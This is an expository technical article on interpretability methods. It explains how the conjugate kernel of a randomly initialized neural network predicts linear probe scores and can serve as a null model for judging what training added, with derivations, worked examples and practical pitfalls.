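# The kernel at initialization as a null model for linear probe accuracy

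## Linear probes, untrained networks and the kernel that connects them

A linear probe is a linear regression or classifier fitted to a neural network's activations to predict a chosen property of the input. The activations are the numbers that a layer's units output for a given input. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network, so the probe can use only information that the activations already contain. Researchers use probes to find out which properties a network represents and in which layer. For example, they might probe an image model for the position of an object, or a language model for the grammatical number of a noun.

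Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. For a layer with activations $h$, the probe predicts class probabilities as $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$. Only $W$ and $b$ are trained, and fitting them is a convex problem with no suboptimal local minima, so differences between layers reflect the activations rather than luck in fitting the probes.

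The researcher fits the probe on one set of labelled inputs and scores it on a held-out set. The probe score is the held-out accuracy if the property is a class, and the held-out $R^2$ (the share of the property's variance that the predictions account for) if the property is a number. Holding data out matters because a layer often has more units than the probe has training examples, and a linear probe can then fit almost any labels perfectly, including random ones.

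Researchers commonly conclude from a high held-out score that the network has learned to represent the property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, describe this as the standard methodology and consider it too permissive. Researchers who draw this conclusion assume, often without checking, that the probe would have scored clearly lower on the untrained network.

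### What a random layer already provides

Alain and Bengio, who introduced linear probes, already found evidence against that assumption. They trained a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and placed probes before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step. They measured the probes' test error at the start and end of training. Even at the start, when all the weights were random, the error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. The largest drop came at the first ReLU, the function $\max(0,z)$ that sets negative values to zero. Training lowered the error further, but someone who saw only the 98% accuracy of a probe on the random network could mistake it for a result of training.

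No layer can add information about the digit that was missing from the pixels, but even a layer with random weights can rearrange that information so that a linear probe can use more of it. The rearrangement has to be nonlinear to help, because a linear probe on a random linear map is still a linear function of the pixels. Applying a ReLU to each random weighted sum of pixels makes it nonlinear, and the probe can then combine many of these functions into one that no linear classifier on pixels could match. This fits with where Alain and Bengio saw the largest gain.

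Random features are the outputs of a layer whose random weights stay fixed while only a linear readout is fitted. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, designed such features as a substitute for kernel methods that needs less computation. Kernel methods predict from a kernel, a function that takes two inputs and returns the inner product of their feature vectors, which measures how similar the inputs are. The inner products of the random features approximated a chosen kernel, and ordinary linear methods applied to these features outperformed the large-scale kernel machines of the time.

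Kutluozen and colleagues apply this to probes. Suppose the inner products of the random features approach some kernel as the number of features grows, and the property belongs to the space of functions that kernel can express. Then, with enough features, a linear readout recovers the property to any desired precision with high probability. The number of features needed has to be found empirically. In their simulation, with two underlying variables to recover, an untrained network reached an $R^2$ of nearly 1 at about 100 hidden units.

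The usual safeguards do not detect this. Researchers have long worried that a flexible probe might learn the task by itself, and they check for that with *control tasks*, in which the same probe has to predict arbitrary labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) covers these tasks along with selectivity, a measure meant to separate the representation's contribution from the probe's capacity. But a random layer is part of the representation. A linear probe on an untrained network can score at chance on shuffled labels and still do well on the real ones.

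The missing comparison is with the network's own architecture before training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotion in a dead fish, recommends running the same analysis on the same architecture with randomized weights and treating that untrained network as a null model. For a probe, a null model gives the score to expect if training had contributed nothing, and an untrained network is the simplest way to get one.

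The gap between trained and untrained networks varies widely. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that an untrained graph network came within 0.036 of the trained one on every molecular property, while in *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) the median accuracy rose from 0.653 without training to 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint. The kernel is meant to predict which properties a linear probe can decode from an untrained network, and to explain why.

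### A ridge probe sees only the Gram matrix

Take $n$ training inputs and a layer with $p$ units. Let $H$ be the $n \times p$ matrix whose $i$-th row $h_i$ holds the activations for input $i$, and let $y$ be the vector of the $n$ labels. Ridge regression, the most convenient kind of linear probe for mathematical purposes, chooses the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\|y - Hw\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2 .$$

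The number $\lambda > 0$ is the ridge penalty. It discourages large weights, and it makes the solution unique even when there are more units than examples. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) places it within a wider family of linear decoders that differ in how they penalize $w$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = (H^\top H + \lambda I_p)^{-1} H^\top y .$$

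Now $(H^\top H + \lambda I_p)H^\top = H^\top (HH^\top + \lambda I_n)$, as multiplying out both sides confirms. Moving the two inverses across turns the solution into $w = H^\top (HH^\top + \lambda I_n)^{-1} y$. For a new input $x_*$ with activations $h_*$, the probe therefore predicts

$$f(x_*) = h_*^\top w = k_*^\top (K + \lambda I_n)^{-1} y, \qquad K = HH^\top, \quad k_* = H h_* .$$

$K$ is the Gram matrix of inner products $K_{ij} = h_i^\top h_j$ between the activations of every pair of training inputs, and $k_*$ holds the inner products between the new input's activations and those of each training input. The right-hand side is the formula for kernel ridge regression. With a single training example it reduces to $f(x_*) = y_1\, h_1^\top h_* / (h_1^\top h_1 + \lambda)$, so the prediction is the training label scaled in proportion to the new input's similarity to the training input.

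The probe's predictions depend on the activations only through their inner products. Probes on two layers with different widths and entirely different units will make identical predictions, for every property and every penalty, as long as the layers' inner products agree on the training and test inputs. Rotating the activations also leaves the predictions unchanged, because this preserves their inner products. A theory of the Gram matrix is therefore enough to give a theory of the probe score, without matching the units of one random network to those of another.

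A few practical details follow from the same formula:

- Dividing the activations by $\sqrt{p}$ divides the Gram matrix by $p$, so a penalty of $\lambda$ on the raw activations corresponds to $\lambda/p$ on the rescaled ones. A comparison between layers of different widths has to respect this.
- An unpenalized intercept amounts to centring the activations and the labels on their training means, and the kernel needs the same centring.
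- Rescaling every unit to equal variance, a common preprocessing step, changes the inner products and so changes the kernel.

Many classification probes use logistic regression rather than ridge regression. Logistic regression has no closed-form solution, but with the same squared penalty its optimal weights are still a weighted sum of the training activations, so the Gram matrix still determines the predictions. The equivalence fails for probes with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights, because those probes depend on which units carry the signal.

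### The conjugate kernel and the neural tangent kernel

In an untrained network the Gram matrix is random, since the weights are. In a wide layer it is hardly random at all. Take one hidden layer of $N$ units, where unit $i$ outputs $\phi(w_i^\top x)$ and the $w_i$ are independent random draws. Divided by $N$, the inner product of the activations for inputs $x$ and $x'$ is an average over independent units, and by the law of large numbers it settles on its expected value:

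$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(w_i^\top x)\,\phi(w_i^\top x') \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_w\!\left[\phi(w^\top x)\,\phi(w^\top x')\right] \quad \text{as } N \to \infty .$$

This limit is the conjugate kernel. Deeper layers also have conjugate kernels, each computed recursively from that of the layer before. The kernel depends on the architecture, the nonlinearity and the variances of the initial weights, but not on the particular weights drawn, so all sufficiently wide untrained copies of a network share it. Replacing $K$ with this kernel in the formula above gives the prediction of a ridge probe on an infinitely wide untrained layer.

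Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a network with one hidden layer and random weights converges to a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, as the layer grows. He did not supply the covariance function of this process, which Williams calculated for certain nonlinearities in *Computing with infinite networks*. In 2009 Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, derived the kernels of infinitely wide random layers with step and ReLU activations and composed them to imitate deep networks.

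Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016) proved the result closest to probing in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*. They showed that training only the last layer of a large enough, randomly initialized network can approximate any function in the space of its kernel. The required size depends on the function's norm in that space, which roughly measures how hard the function is to express with the kernel. *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network* (Daniely, 2017) used the kernel's present name, "conjugate kernel", in its title and extended the guarantee to ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent.

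The kernel is also commonly called the NNGP kernel, for neural network Gaussian process. This name goes back to *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017), which extended Neal's result to deep networks. The paper's version multiplies the kernel by the variance of the next layer's weights and adds the variance of its biases. Its formula for the average Bayesian prediction is the ridge formula with the variance of the label noise in place of the penalty.

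The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, concerns a different procedure. It is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output $f$ at two inputs, taken over all the weights $\theta$:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top\, \nabla_\theta f(x') .$$

The gradients matter because changing the weights to correct the error on one input also changes the output on others. Under gradient descent with very small steps on the squared error, the output at $x$ changes at the rate $\sum_j \Theta(x,x_j)\,(y_j - f(x_j))$, so $\Theta(x,x_j)$ measures how strongly the error on training input $x_j$ affects the prediction for $x$. In general, $\Theta$ changes as the weights change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that, with a suitable scaling of the weights, $\Theta$ converges to a fixed kernel as the layers grow infinitely wide, and that in this limit it stays constant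 throughout training. Training every weight of such a network on squared error is then equivalent to kernel regression with the NTK.

The conjugate kernel describes networks in which gradient descent adjusts only the top layer, and the NTK describes networks in which it adjusts every layer. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) calls these "weakly-trained" and "fully-trained" networks.

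An example from the survey by Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, makes the relation between the kernels visible. Let a network with one hidden layer compute $f(x) = N^{-1/2}\sum_i a_i\,\phi(w_i x)$ for a single number $x$, with all weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. In the limit of infinite width,

$$\Theta(x,x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(wx)\,\phi(wx')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[a^2\,\phi'(wx)\,\phi'(wx')\big]\,xx' .$$

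The first term, the conjugate kernel, comes from the gradients with respect to the output weights $a_i$. The second comes from the gradients with respect to the hidden weights $w_i$. Freezing the hidden weights removes the second term, so the NTK equals the conjugate kernel. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2019) points out that, at any depth, the NTK reduces to the NNGP kernel when only the last layer is trained.

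Fitting a linear probe trains only a final linear layer on fixed activations, so the right baseline for its score is the conjugate kernel of the probed layer. The NTK, which describes training all layers, would give a baseline that is too high for some properties and too low for others. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, found that training all layers beats training only the last one when the target function is complex, and that the reverse holds for simple targets. The NTK is useful later in the method, for judging whether training should have changed the hidden activations at all.

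### Using the kernel as a null model

The null hypothesis is that training contributed nothing to the probe score, and the conjugate kernel predicts the score under that hypothesis. If the trained network scores about as predicted, the score is no evidence that training put the property there. If it scores higher than predicted by more than the variation among untrained copies, training has made the property easier to recover linearly. Probe scores cannot establish whether the network uses the property.

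For a single network and a single property, probing a few untrained copies is often better than using the kernel, since the copies have the true width and depth and involve no approximation. The kernel helps explain the scores by showing which properties an architecture makes easy to probe before any training, how the score should grow with the number of labelled examples, and how a different depth or nonlinearity would change it. It also helps find mistakes, because a large gap between an untrained copy's score and the kernel's prediction points to a narrow layer, a mismatched penalty or a bug.

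In practice the work goes in this order:

1. Compute the conjugate kernel of the probed layer on the inputs of the probe, from the architecture and the distribution of its initial weights.
2. Combine the kernel with the labels, the number of training examples and the ridge penalty to predict the held-out score.
3. Correct the prediction for the actual width of the layer, and check how much of the input survives the random layers beneath it.
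4. Work out whether training should have moved the activations at all. A very wide network can fit its task by lazy training, in which the output changes while the hidden activations stay close to where they began, and a probe on those activations should then score what it scored before.
5. Fit the same probe, with the same preprocessing and penalty, to the trained network and to several untrained copies, and compare all of them with the prediction.

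## Computing the kernel of an untrained network

A layer's conjugate kernel can be obtained without the labels, either by calculating it from the architecture, layer by layer, or by drawing the random weights many times and averaging the resulting Gram matrices.

### The recursion for a fully connected network

In a fully connected network, unit $i$ of layer $l$ takes a weighted sum of the activations below it, adds a bias and applies the nonlinearity $\phi$:

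$$z_i^l(x) = b_i^l + \sum_{j=1}^{N_{l-1}} W_{ij}^l\, h_j^{l-1}(x), \qquad h_i^l(x) = \phi\big(z_i^l(x)\big), \qquad h^0(x) = x .$$

The sum $z_i^l$ is the unit's pre-activation, and $h_i^l$ is its activation, which some papers call the post-activation. The weights are independent draws with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N_{l-1}$, where $N_{l-1}$ is the width of the layer below. The biases have mean zero and variance $\sigma_b^2$. Dividing the weight variance by the width keeps the size of the sum stable as the network gets wider.

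The kernel is computable because the pre-activations become Gaussian as the width grows. Take Gaussian weights and biases, and suppose for a moment that the activations of layer $l-1$ are fixed. Then $z_i^l$ is a sum of Gaussian variables with fixed coefficients, so it is Gaussian too. Its covariance between inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

$$\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \frac{1}{N_{l-1}} \sum_{j} h_j^{l-1}(x)\, h_j^{l-1}(x') .$$

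This covariance varies from one draw of the weights to the next because the activations in layer $l-1$ are random. As that layer widens, the average over its units converges to its expected value, just as it does for a single hidden layer, so in the limit every draw gives the same Gaussian. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) used this argument for convolutional networks and proved that it holds when all the hidden layers widen together. If the weights are not Gaussian, the central limit theorem gives the same result, because each pre-activation in a wide network is a sum of many small independent terms.

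Covariances fully determine a Gaussian with mean zero, so the recursion only has to carry the kernel from layer to layer. Write $C^l$ for the conjugate kernel of layer $l$ and $Q^l$ for the covariance of its pre-activations. Starting from $C^0(x,x') = x^\top x'/N_0$, each layer takes two steps:

$$Q^l(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, C^{l-1}(x,x'),$$

$$C^l(x,x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(v)\big], \qquad (u,v) \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \begin{pmatrix} Q^l(x,x) & Q^l(x,x') \\ Q^l(x,x') & Q^l(x',x') \end{pmatrix}\right).$$

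The expectation involves only two Gaussian variables, no matter how many dimensions the input has. Repeating the steps gives the kernel of any deeper layer, but many repetitions can erase most of the differences between inputs.

For ReLU and for the error function, which resembles tanh, the expectation has a closed form. For other nonlinearities, Lee and colleagues rescale all the inputs to the same length, tabulate the expectation once on a grid of variances and correlations, and interpolate. This avoids computing a separate numerical integral for every pair of inputs in every layer. They found that computing the kernel this way usually takes less time than solving the regression that follows.

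### The formula for ReLU

Let $u$ and $v$ have variances $q$ and $q'$ and correlation $c$. For ReLU,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(v)\big] = \frac{\sqrt{qq'}}{2\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-c^2} + c\,(\pi - \arccos c)\Big).$$

If the two inputs are the same, then $c = 1$ and the expression equals $q/2$. ReLU discards the negative half of a symmetric distribution and with it half of the mean square. A weight variance of $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ makes up for this loss. With that variance and no biases, each input's mean squared activation stays constant from layer to layer, and only the cosines between inputs change. A cosine of $c$ in one layer becomes

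$$\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2} + c\,(\pi - \arccos c)}{\pi}$$

in the next.

For inputs at right angles, $c = 0$ and the new cosine is $1/\pi \approx 0.318$. The two inputs' pre-activations are independent, but ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average product is positive. For opposite inputs, $c = -1$ and the new cosine is 0, because every unit active for one input is inactive for the other.

### Four inputs and XOR

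Suppose the probe has to predict the product of the two signs for the four inputs $(\pm 1, \pm 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which all have length 1. This product is the XOR function, which no linear function of the raw coordinates can produce.

Each input has a cosine of 1 with itself, 0 with the two inputs that differ from it in one sign, and $-1$ with the input that differs in both. After one random ReLU layer these cosines become 1, 0.318 and 0. In the order $(+,+), (+,-), (-,+), (-,-)$, the Gram matrix of the layer, scaled to have ones on its diagonal, is

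$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.318 & 0.318 & 0 \\ 0.318 & 1 & 0 & 0.318 \\ 0.318 & 0 & 1 & 0.318 \\ 0 & 0.318 & 0.318 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The values of XOR on these inputs form the vector $(1, -1, -1, 1)$. Multiplying the matrix by this vector gives $1 - 0.318 - 0.318 + 0 = 0.363$ in the first position (computed before rounding), and the same number times the original sign in the others. XOR is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.363. The same calculation works for the constant function and for each coordinate:

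| Function of the input | Eigenvalue on raw inputs | Eigenvalue after one ReLU layer |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1.637 |
| First coordinate | 2 | 1.000 |
| Second coordinate | 2 | 1.000 |
| XOR (product of coordinates) | 0 | 0.363 |

On the training inputs, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ multiplies the component of the labels along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$ by $\mu/(\mu + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a probe on the random layer outputs 0.91 times the true value for a coordinate and 0.78 times the true value for XOR, so it gets the sign of XOR right on all four inputs. A probe on the raw inputs predicts 0 for XOR everywhere, whatever the penalty. One random layer therefore makes XOR linearly readable, though less easily than the coordinates.

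Yang and Salman proved a general version of this result for inputs whose coordinates are all $\pm 1$. Products of coordinates are then eigenfunctions of the kernel of every fully connected network, at any depth, so the architecture affects only the eigenvalues.

Whether an eigenvalue is zero can depend on the nonlinearity and the biases. If the example uses tanh instead of ReLU and has no biases, every unit is an odd function, so reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. XOR has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so no weighted sum of these units can produce it, and its eigenvalue is exactly 0 at every depth. Random biases break this symmetry and make XOR readable again.

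### Averaging over untrained copies

The alternative to the formula is Monte Carlo estimation. The researcher initializes $M$ copies of the network with fresh random weights, runs the inputs through each one, and averages the Gram matrices:

$$\hat{C}(x,x') = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i(x;\theta_m)\, h_i(x';\theta_m),$$

where $\theta_m$ stands for the weights of copy $m$ and $N$ is the width of the probed layer. Novak and colleagues introduced this estimator for kernels that are too expensive to calculate or have no known formula. The variance of each entry is proportional to $1/(MN)$. There is also a bias that depends only on the width, so more copies do not remove it, but it was small relative to the variance in their experiments. The error depended almost entirely on the product $MN$, so many narrow copies did about as well as a few wide ones. They also found a dip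 in accuracy where the number of random features roughly equalled the rank of the kernel matrix, because the estimated matrix was then nearly singular. A researcher can avoid this by using many more features than inputs or a larger ridge penalty.

The formula is preferable when one exists for the architecture, because it has no sampling noise and lets a researcher see directly how changing the depth or the bias variance affects the kernel. When the expectation has a closed form, the amount of computation for $n$ inputs and $L$ fully connected layers grows as $n^2L$. *Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) presented a software library that automates the calculation by translating each operation of a network into an operation on its kernel. The library can also compute a Monte Carlo estimate from the same model definition, so a researcher can check the two kernels against each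 other. In a test on a 28-layer residual network, the estimates approached the formula's values as the network got wider and more copies were averaged.

Monte Carlo estimation is preferable when the network contains an operation without a known formula, or when the formula needs too much memory. It works for any network that can be run, and takes $M$ passes over the data plus the computation of inner products between activations. Either way, solving the regression takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training inputs, which in practice limits the method to thousands or tens of thousands of labelled examples.

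A single untrained copy differs from the average because its Gram matrix contains random error and because it gives the probe fewer features. *Tensor Programs I* (Yang, 2019) measured the error for four architectures at widths from 32 to 8,192, and found that the relative distance to the infinite-width kernel fell roughly as one over the square root of the width. The number of features differs because averaging $M$ Gram matrices is equivalent, up to scale, to placing the activations of all $M$ copies side by side. The averaged kernel therefore describes a probe with $MN$ features, which will usually score higher than a probe on one copy with $N$.

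In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022) trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, using one output from each of many random networks as its features. Test accuracy rose steadily as they added networks. With 3,072 networks, as many as there are pixel values in an image, the classifier was more accurate than a linear classifier trained on the pixels, for every nonlinear architecture they compared. To estimate what one untrained network would score, it is therefore better to probe the copies separately and average their scores than to average their Gram matrices.

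### The kernel as a predictor of trained accuracy

In *Towards NNGP-guided Neural Architecture Search*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested Monte Carlo kernels on NAS-Bench-101, a public collection of about 423,000 convolutional architectures with their CIFAR-10 accuracies after training. For each architecture, they estimated the kernel of the last hidden layer from between 1 and 32 random initializations. They then fitted kernel ridge regression to between 100 and 8,000 labelled images and measured its accuracy on other images. This accuracy is the predicted score of a linear probe for the image's class on an untrained network.

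They compared the resulting ranking of architectures with the ranking by accuracy after 108 epochs, or passes through the training data. By Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, the kernel matched or beat the usual shortcut in architecture search, which is to rank networks after brief training, here 4 or 12 epochs. It used about a tenth of the computation. By their formula, one random initialization of an average network in the collection, with 8,000 training and 10,000 validation images, takes about $5 \times 10^{13}$ operations, nearly all of them for running the network on the images. Four epochs of training take about $8 \times 10^{14}$.

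The kernel was better at ruling out poor architectures than at finding the best ones. Many versions of it predicted whether a network would finish above the median more accurately than 12 epochs of training did, but 12 epochs of training better identified the top 20%, 5% and 1%. Park and colleagues also used the kernel to rank 10,000 architectures for ImageNet, a larger and harder image dataset, and the best of the kernel's top ten did worse than the best of ten picked at random. Nearly all networks in the collection these architectures came from perform well, so there were few poor ones to rule out.

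Some of the kernel's errors involved networks with few or no residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. These networks often had low kernel accuracy but did well after long training. Model size does not explain the kernel's success, because kernel accuracy correlated only weakly with the number of parameters.

The study suggests that part of the difference in probe scores between two trained architectures may have existed before training. A ranking cannot show how much training raised any score. The errors on networks with few residual connections also show that training can improve a network a lot when its initial kernel looks poor.

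### Convolutional layers and pooling

In a convolutional layer, units share weights across positions in the image, so the kernel has to keep track of positions as well as inputs. Let $C_{\alpha\alpha'}(x,x')$ be the expected product of a channel's activation at position $\alpha$ in $x$ and its activation at position $\alpha'$ in $x'$. The number of channels takes the place of the width. For a filter that covers $2k+1$ positions with equal weight variance, Novak and colleagues replace the step from $C$ to $Q$ with

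$$Q_{\alpha\alpha'}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2k+1} \sum_{\beta=-k}^{k} C_{\alpha+\beta,\,\alpha'+\beta}(x,x') .$$

The nonlinearity then acts on each pair of positions as in a fully connected network. *Deep Convolutional Networks as shallow Gaussian Processes* (2018) derived kernels for convolutional and residual networks at about the same time.

The probe's kernel depends on how the probe reads the layer. If the probe receives the activations at all $d$ positions as one long vector, its kernel is the average over matching positions, $\frac{1}{d}\sum_\alpha C_{\alpha\alpha}(x,x')$. If the researcher first averages each channel over the image (global average pooling), the kernel is $\frac{1}{d^2}\sum_{\alpha,\alpha'} C_{\alpha\alpha'}(x,x')$, which includes every pair of positions. For a layer with $32 \times 32$ positions, pooling therefore requires about a million numbers for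 each pair of images instead of 1,024. Novak and colleagues considered the exact calculation with pooling impractical and used Monte Carlo estimates. Arora and colleagues later found an exact algorithm that runs efficiently on graphics processors.

Pooling changes which properties a linear probe can read. Without pooling, the kernel is identical to that of a network with separate random weights at every position, so weight sharing has no effect on the probe in the infinite-width limit. With pooling, the kernel hardly changes when an object moves across the image, except for effects at the edges. This helps a probe for the kind of object but hurts a probe for its position. Pooled activations and the full feature map therefore need separate baselines.

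### Residual connections and normalization

A residual connection adds the kernels of its two paths if the last weights of the added branch are random with mean zero and independent of everything before them, because the products between the two paths then average to zero. In the XOR example, suppose a network adds a random linear projection of the ReLU layer to the raw inputs, with both parts on the same scale. The eigenvalues in the table become 1.637 for the constant, 3 for each coordinate and 0.363 for XOR. XOR's share of the total falls from 9% to under 5%, because the residual connection preserves what was already linear in the input.

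Layer normalization rescales each input's activations to a standard size. This divides the kernel $Q(x,x')$ by $\sqrt{Q(x,x)\,Q(x',x')}$, which turns it into a cosine.

Batch normalization is harder to handle because it normalizes each unit using its mean and variance over a batch of inputs. In training mode, the activations for one image, and therefore the kernel, depend on the other images in the batch. In evaluation mode, the network uses a stored mean and variance, which start at 0 and 1. As Amid and colleagues point out, batch normalization then has no effect on an untrained network.

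The choice of mode matters. Park and colleagues used stored averages close to their starting values. When they replaced these with statistics from real images, the kernel's accuracy rose on average, but its agreement with the trained ranking fell to about 0.1, close to chance. In evaluation mode, a trained network is normalized but an untrained one effectively is not, so researchers comparing the two should also try untrained copies whose averages come from the probe's training inputs.

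### Recurrent networks and attention

The argument for fully connected networks relies on independent weights in each layer, so it fails for recurrent networks, which apply the same weight matrix at every step. Yang proved that wide networks of nearly all standard types, including recurrent ones, still become Gaussian, and gave a general procedure for calculating their kernels. In one of his examples, a random recurrent network reads two similar sentences about a fox and a dog. Its outputs after "lazy" in one sentence and "dog" in the other are strongly correlated because the preceding words are nearly the same, even though the two words have dissimilar input vectors. An untrained network can therefore give a probe information about context.

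Attention layers, the main component of transformers, cause a more serious difficulty. The output at each position is a weighted average of vectors from all positions. A softmax computes the weights, which are positive and sum to 1, from scores. Each score is the inner product of two random projections of the input, usually divided by the square root of their dimension $d$. Widening the layer adds units but no scores, and the scores stay random at any width. All the units in a head (one set of projections) share the same random attention weights, so averaging the products of their outputs does not give a fixed kernel.

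Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Infinite attention*, proved that the outputs become Gaussian if the number of heads also goes to infinity. Let $\tilde{C}_{ij}(x,x')$ be the kernel of the layer's input at positions $i$ and $j$, let $A_{ai}(x)$ be the attention weight from position $a$ to position $i$, and set all weight variances to 1. The output kernel is then

$$C_{ab}(x,x') = \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{E}\big[A_{ai}(x)\,A_{bj}(x')\big]\, \tilde{C}_{ij}(x,x') .$$

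The scores are Gaussian, and the covariance between the score for positions $a$ and $i$ in $x$ and the score for $b$ and $j$ in $x'$ is $\tilde{C}_{ab}(x,x')\,\tilde{C}_{ij}(x,x')$. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) uses the same result. Without the softmax, the output kernel would be $\tilde{C}_{ab}(x,x') \sum_{i,j} \tilde{C}_{ij}(x,x')^2$, the closed form that Hron and colleagues give. Ordinary transformers use softmax, so computing a null model for them requires estimating the expectation by sampling scores. *Gaussian Process Limit Reveals Structural Benefits of Graph Transformers* (2026) extends the many-head approach to networks that process graphs.

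Dividing the scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$, as Yang did, also gives a fixed kernel. But with independent projections, all the scores then go to zero as the layer widens, so the kernel describes a network whose attention takes a plain average over positions.

Real transformers have finitely many heads and don't use this scaling. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025) derives the limit for the usual scaling and a finite number of heads, which it puts at 1 to 128 in practice. The outputs are Gaussian only when conditioned on the random attention scores, so two infinitely wide copies with different scores have different kernels. Averaging the kernel over many copies gives the many-head kernel, but a single copy's kernel may not be close to it at any width. For transformers with few heads, the null model should therefore be the whole range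 of probe accuracies across untrained copies.

### Common errors

Most disagreements between a calculated kernel and an untrained copy have an ordinary cause:

- The kernel belongs to the wrong layer. Software often counts the linear map, the normalization and the nonlinearity as separate layers, so "layer 3" in the code may not be layer 3 in the recursion.
- The kernel describes activations but the probe reads pre-activations, or the reverse. In the first layer this is a serious error, because the pre-activations are still linear in the input and a linear probe cannot read XOR from them. The pre-activations of layer $l+1$, on the other hand, have the same kernel as the activations of layer $l$ except for a factor of $\sigma_w^2$ and an added constant $\sigma_b^2$. A probe with an intercept and a rescaled penalty makes the same predictions from either.
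- The probe has an intercept but the kernel is uncentred. The recursion and the Monte Carlo formula above both give uncentred kernels. In the XOR example, the constant function accounts for 41% of the sum of the eigenvalues, and centring removes it. For $n$ training inputs, the centred kernel is $PKP$ with $P = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/n$, and the test inputs need centring on the training mean.
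- The variances in the formula differ from those in the code. PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, by default draws the weights of a linear layer with variance $1/(3N)$ for $N$ inputs, so $\sigma_w^2$ is $1/3$ and not 2. In a plain ReLU network without biases, this only rescales the kernel, and rescaling the penalty corrects it. With biases or with tanh, it changes which properties are easy to read. Amid and colleagues found that the accuracy of random features from ResNet-18, a common residual network, varied considerably with the choice of standard initializer.
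- The calculation treats learned embeddings as random. Language models represent each word or word fragment by a vector, its embedding. Under random initialization, different words have nearly unrelated embeddings. Trained embeddings place related words close together, and a probe may be able to read the property directly from them. If the untrained copies keep the trained embeddings, the recursion should start from the Gram matrix of those embeddings, and the comparison then tests only what training did to the layers above. Yang's recurrent network, for example, had random weights but took word vectors learned from text as its input.

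## From the kernel and the labels to a predicted probe score

Predicting a probe score requires both the conjugate kernel and the labels, because the same kernel makes some properties easy to read and others hard. In the four-input example, XOR and each coordinate were single eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, but most real properties mix many eigenvectors. For such a property, the expected score depends on how much of it lies on eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and on how many labelled examples the probe gets.

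### The eigenvalue spectrum and the target alignment

Take a pool of $P$ inputs like those in the probe's test set, and let $K$ be their $P \times P$ Gram matrix under the conjugate kernel, centred if the probe has an intercept. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ have length 1, are orthogonal to one another, and satisfy

$$\frac{1}{P} K v_i = \lambda_i v_i .$$

Each eigenvector assigns one number to every input in the pool, so it is a function of the input sampled at $P$ points. As the pool grows, these functions approach the kernel's eigenfunctions, and the $\lambda_i$ converge to fixed values. A mode is an eigenfunction together with its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalue spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The modes depend on the inputs as well as the network. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* that the same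 kernel can have completely different spectra on textures and natural scenes.

The labels enter through the target alignment, the share of the property's variance that lies on each mode:

$$W_i = \frac{(v_i^\top y)^2}{\|y\|^2},$$

where $y$ holds the centred labels of the pool. The shares add up to 1. They depend only on the eigenvectors, so two networks can have the same spectrum and very different alignments with the same property.

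### The learning-curve formula

For a ridge probe fitted on $p$ examples, the expected error is

$$E = \sum_i W_i E_i, \qquad E_i = \frac{\kappa^2}{(1-\gamma)\,(p\lambda_i + \kappa)^2},$$

$$\kappa = \alpha + \kappa \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{p\lambda_i + \kappa}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_i \frac{p\lambda_i^2}{(p\lambda_i + \kappa)^2}.$$

$E$ is the squared error on new inputs as a share of the property's variance, so the predicted $R^2$ is $1 - E$. $p$ is the number of training examples, not units, and the ridge penalty is $\alpha$ because $\lambda_i$ now stands for an eigenvalue. The $E_i$ are the same for every property, so a researcher needs to calculate them only once.

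$\kappa$ appears on both sides of its equation, which usually has no closed-form solution. The solution lies between $\alpha$ and $\alpha + \sum_i \lambda_i$, and bisection on that interval finds it quickly.

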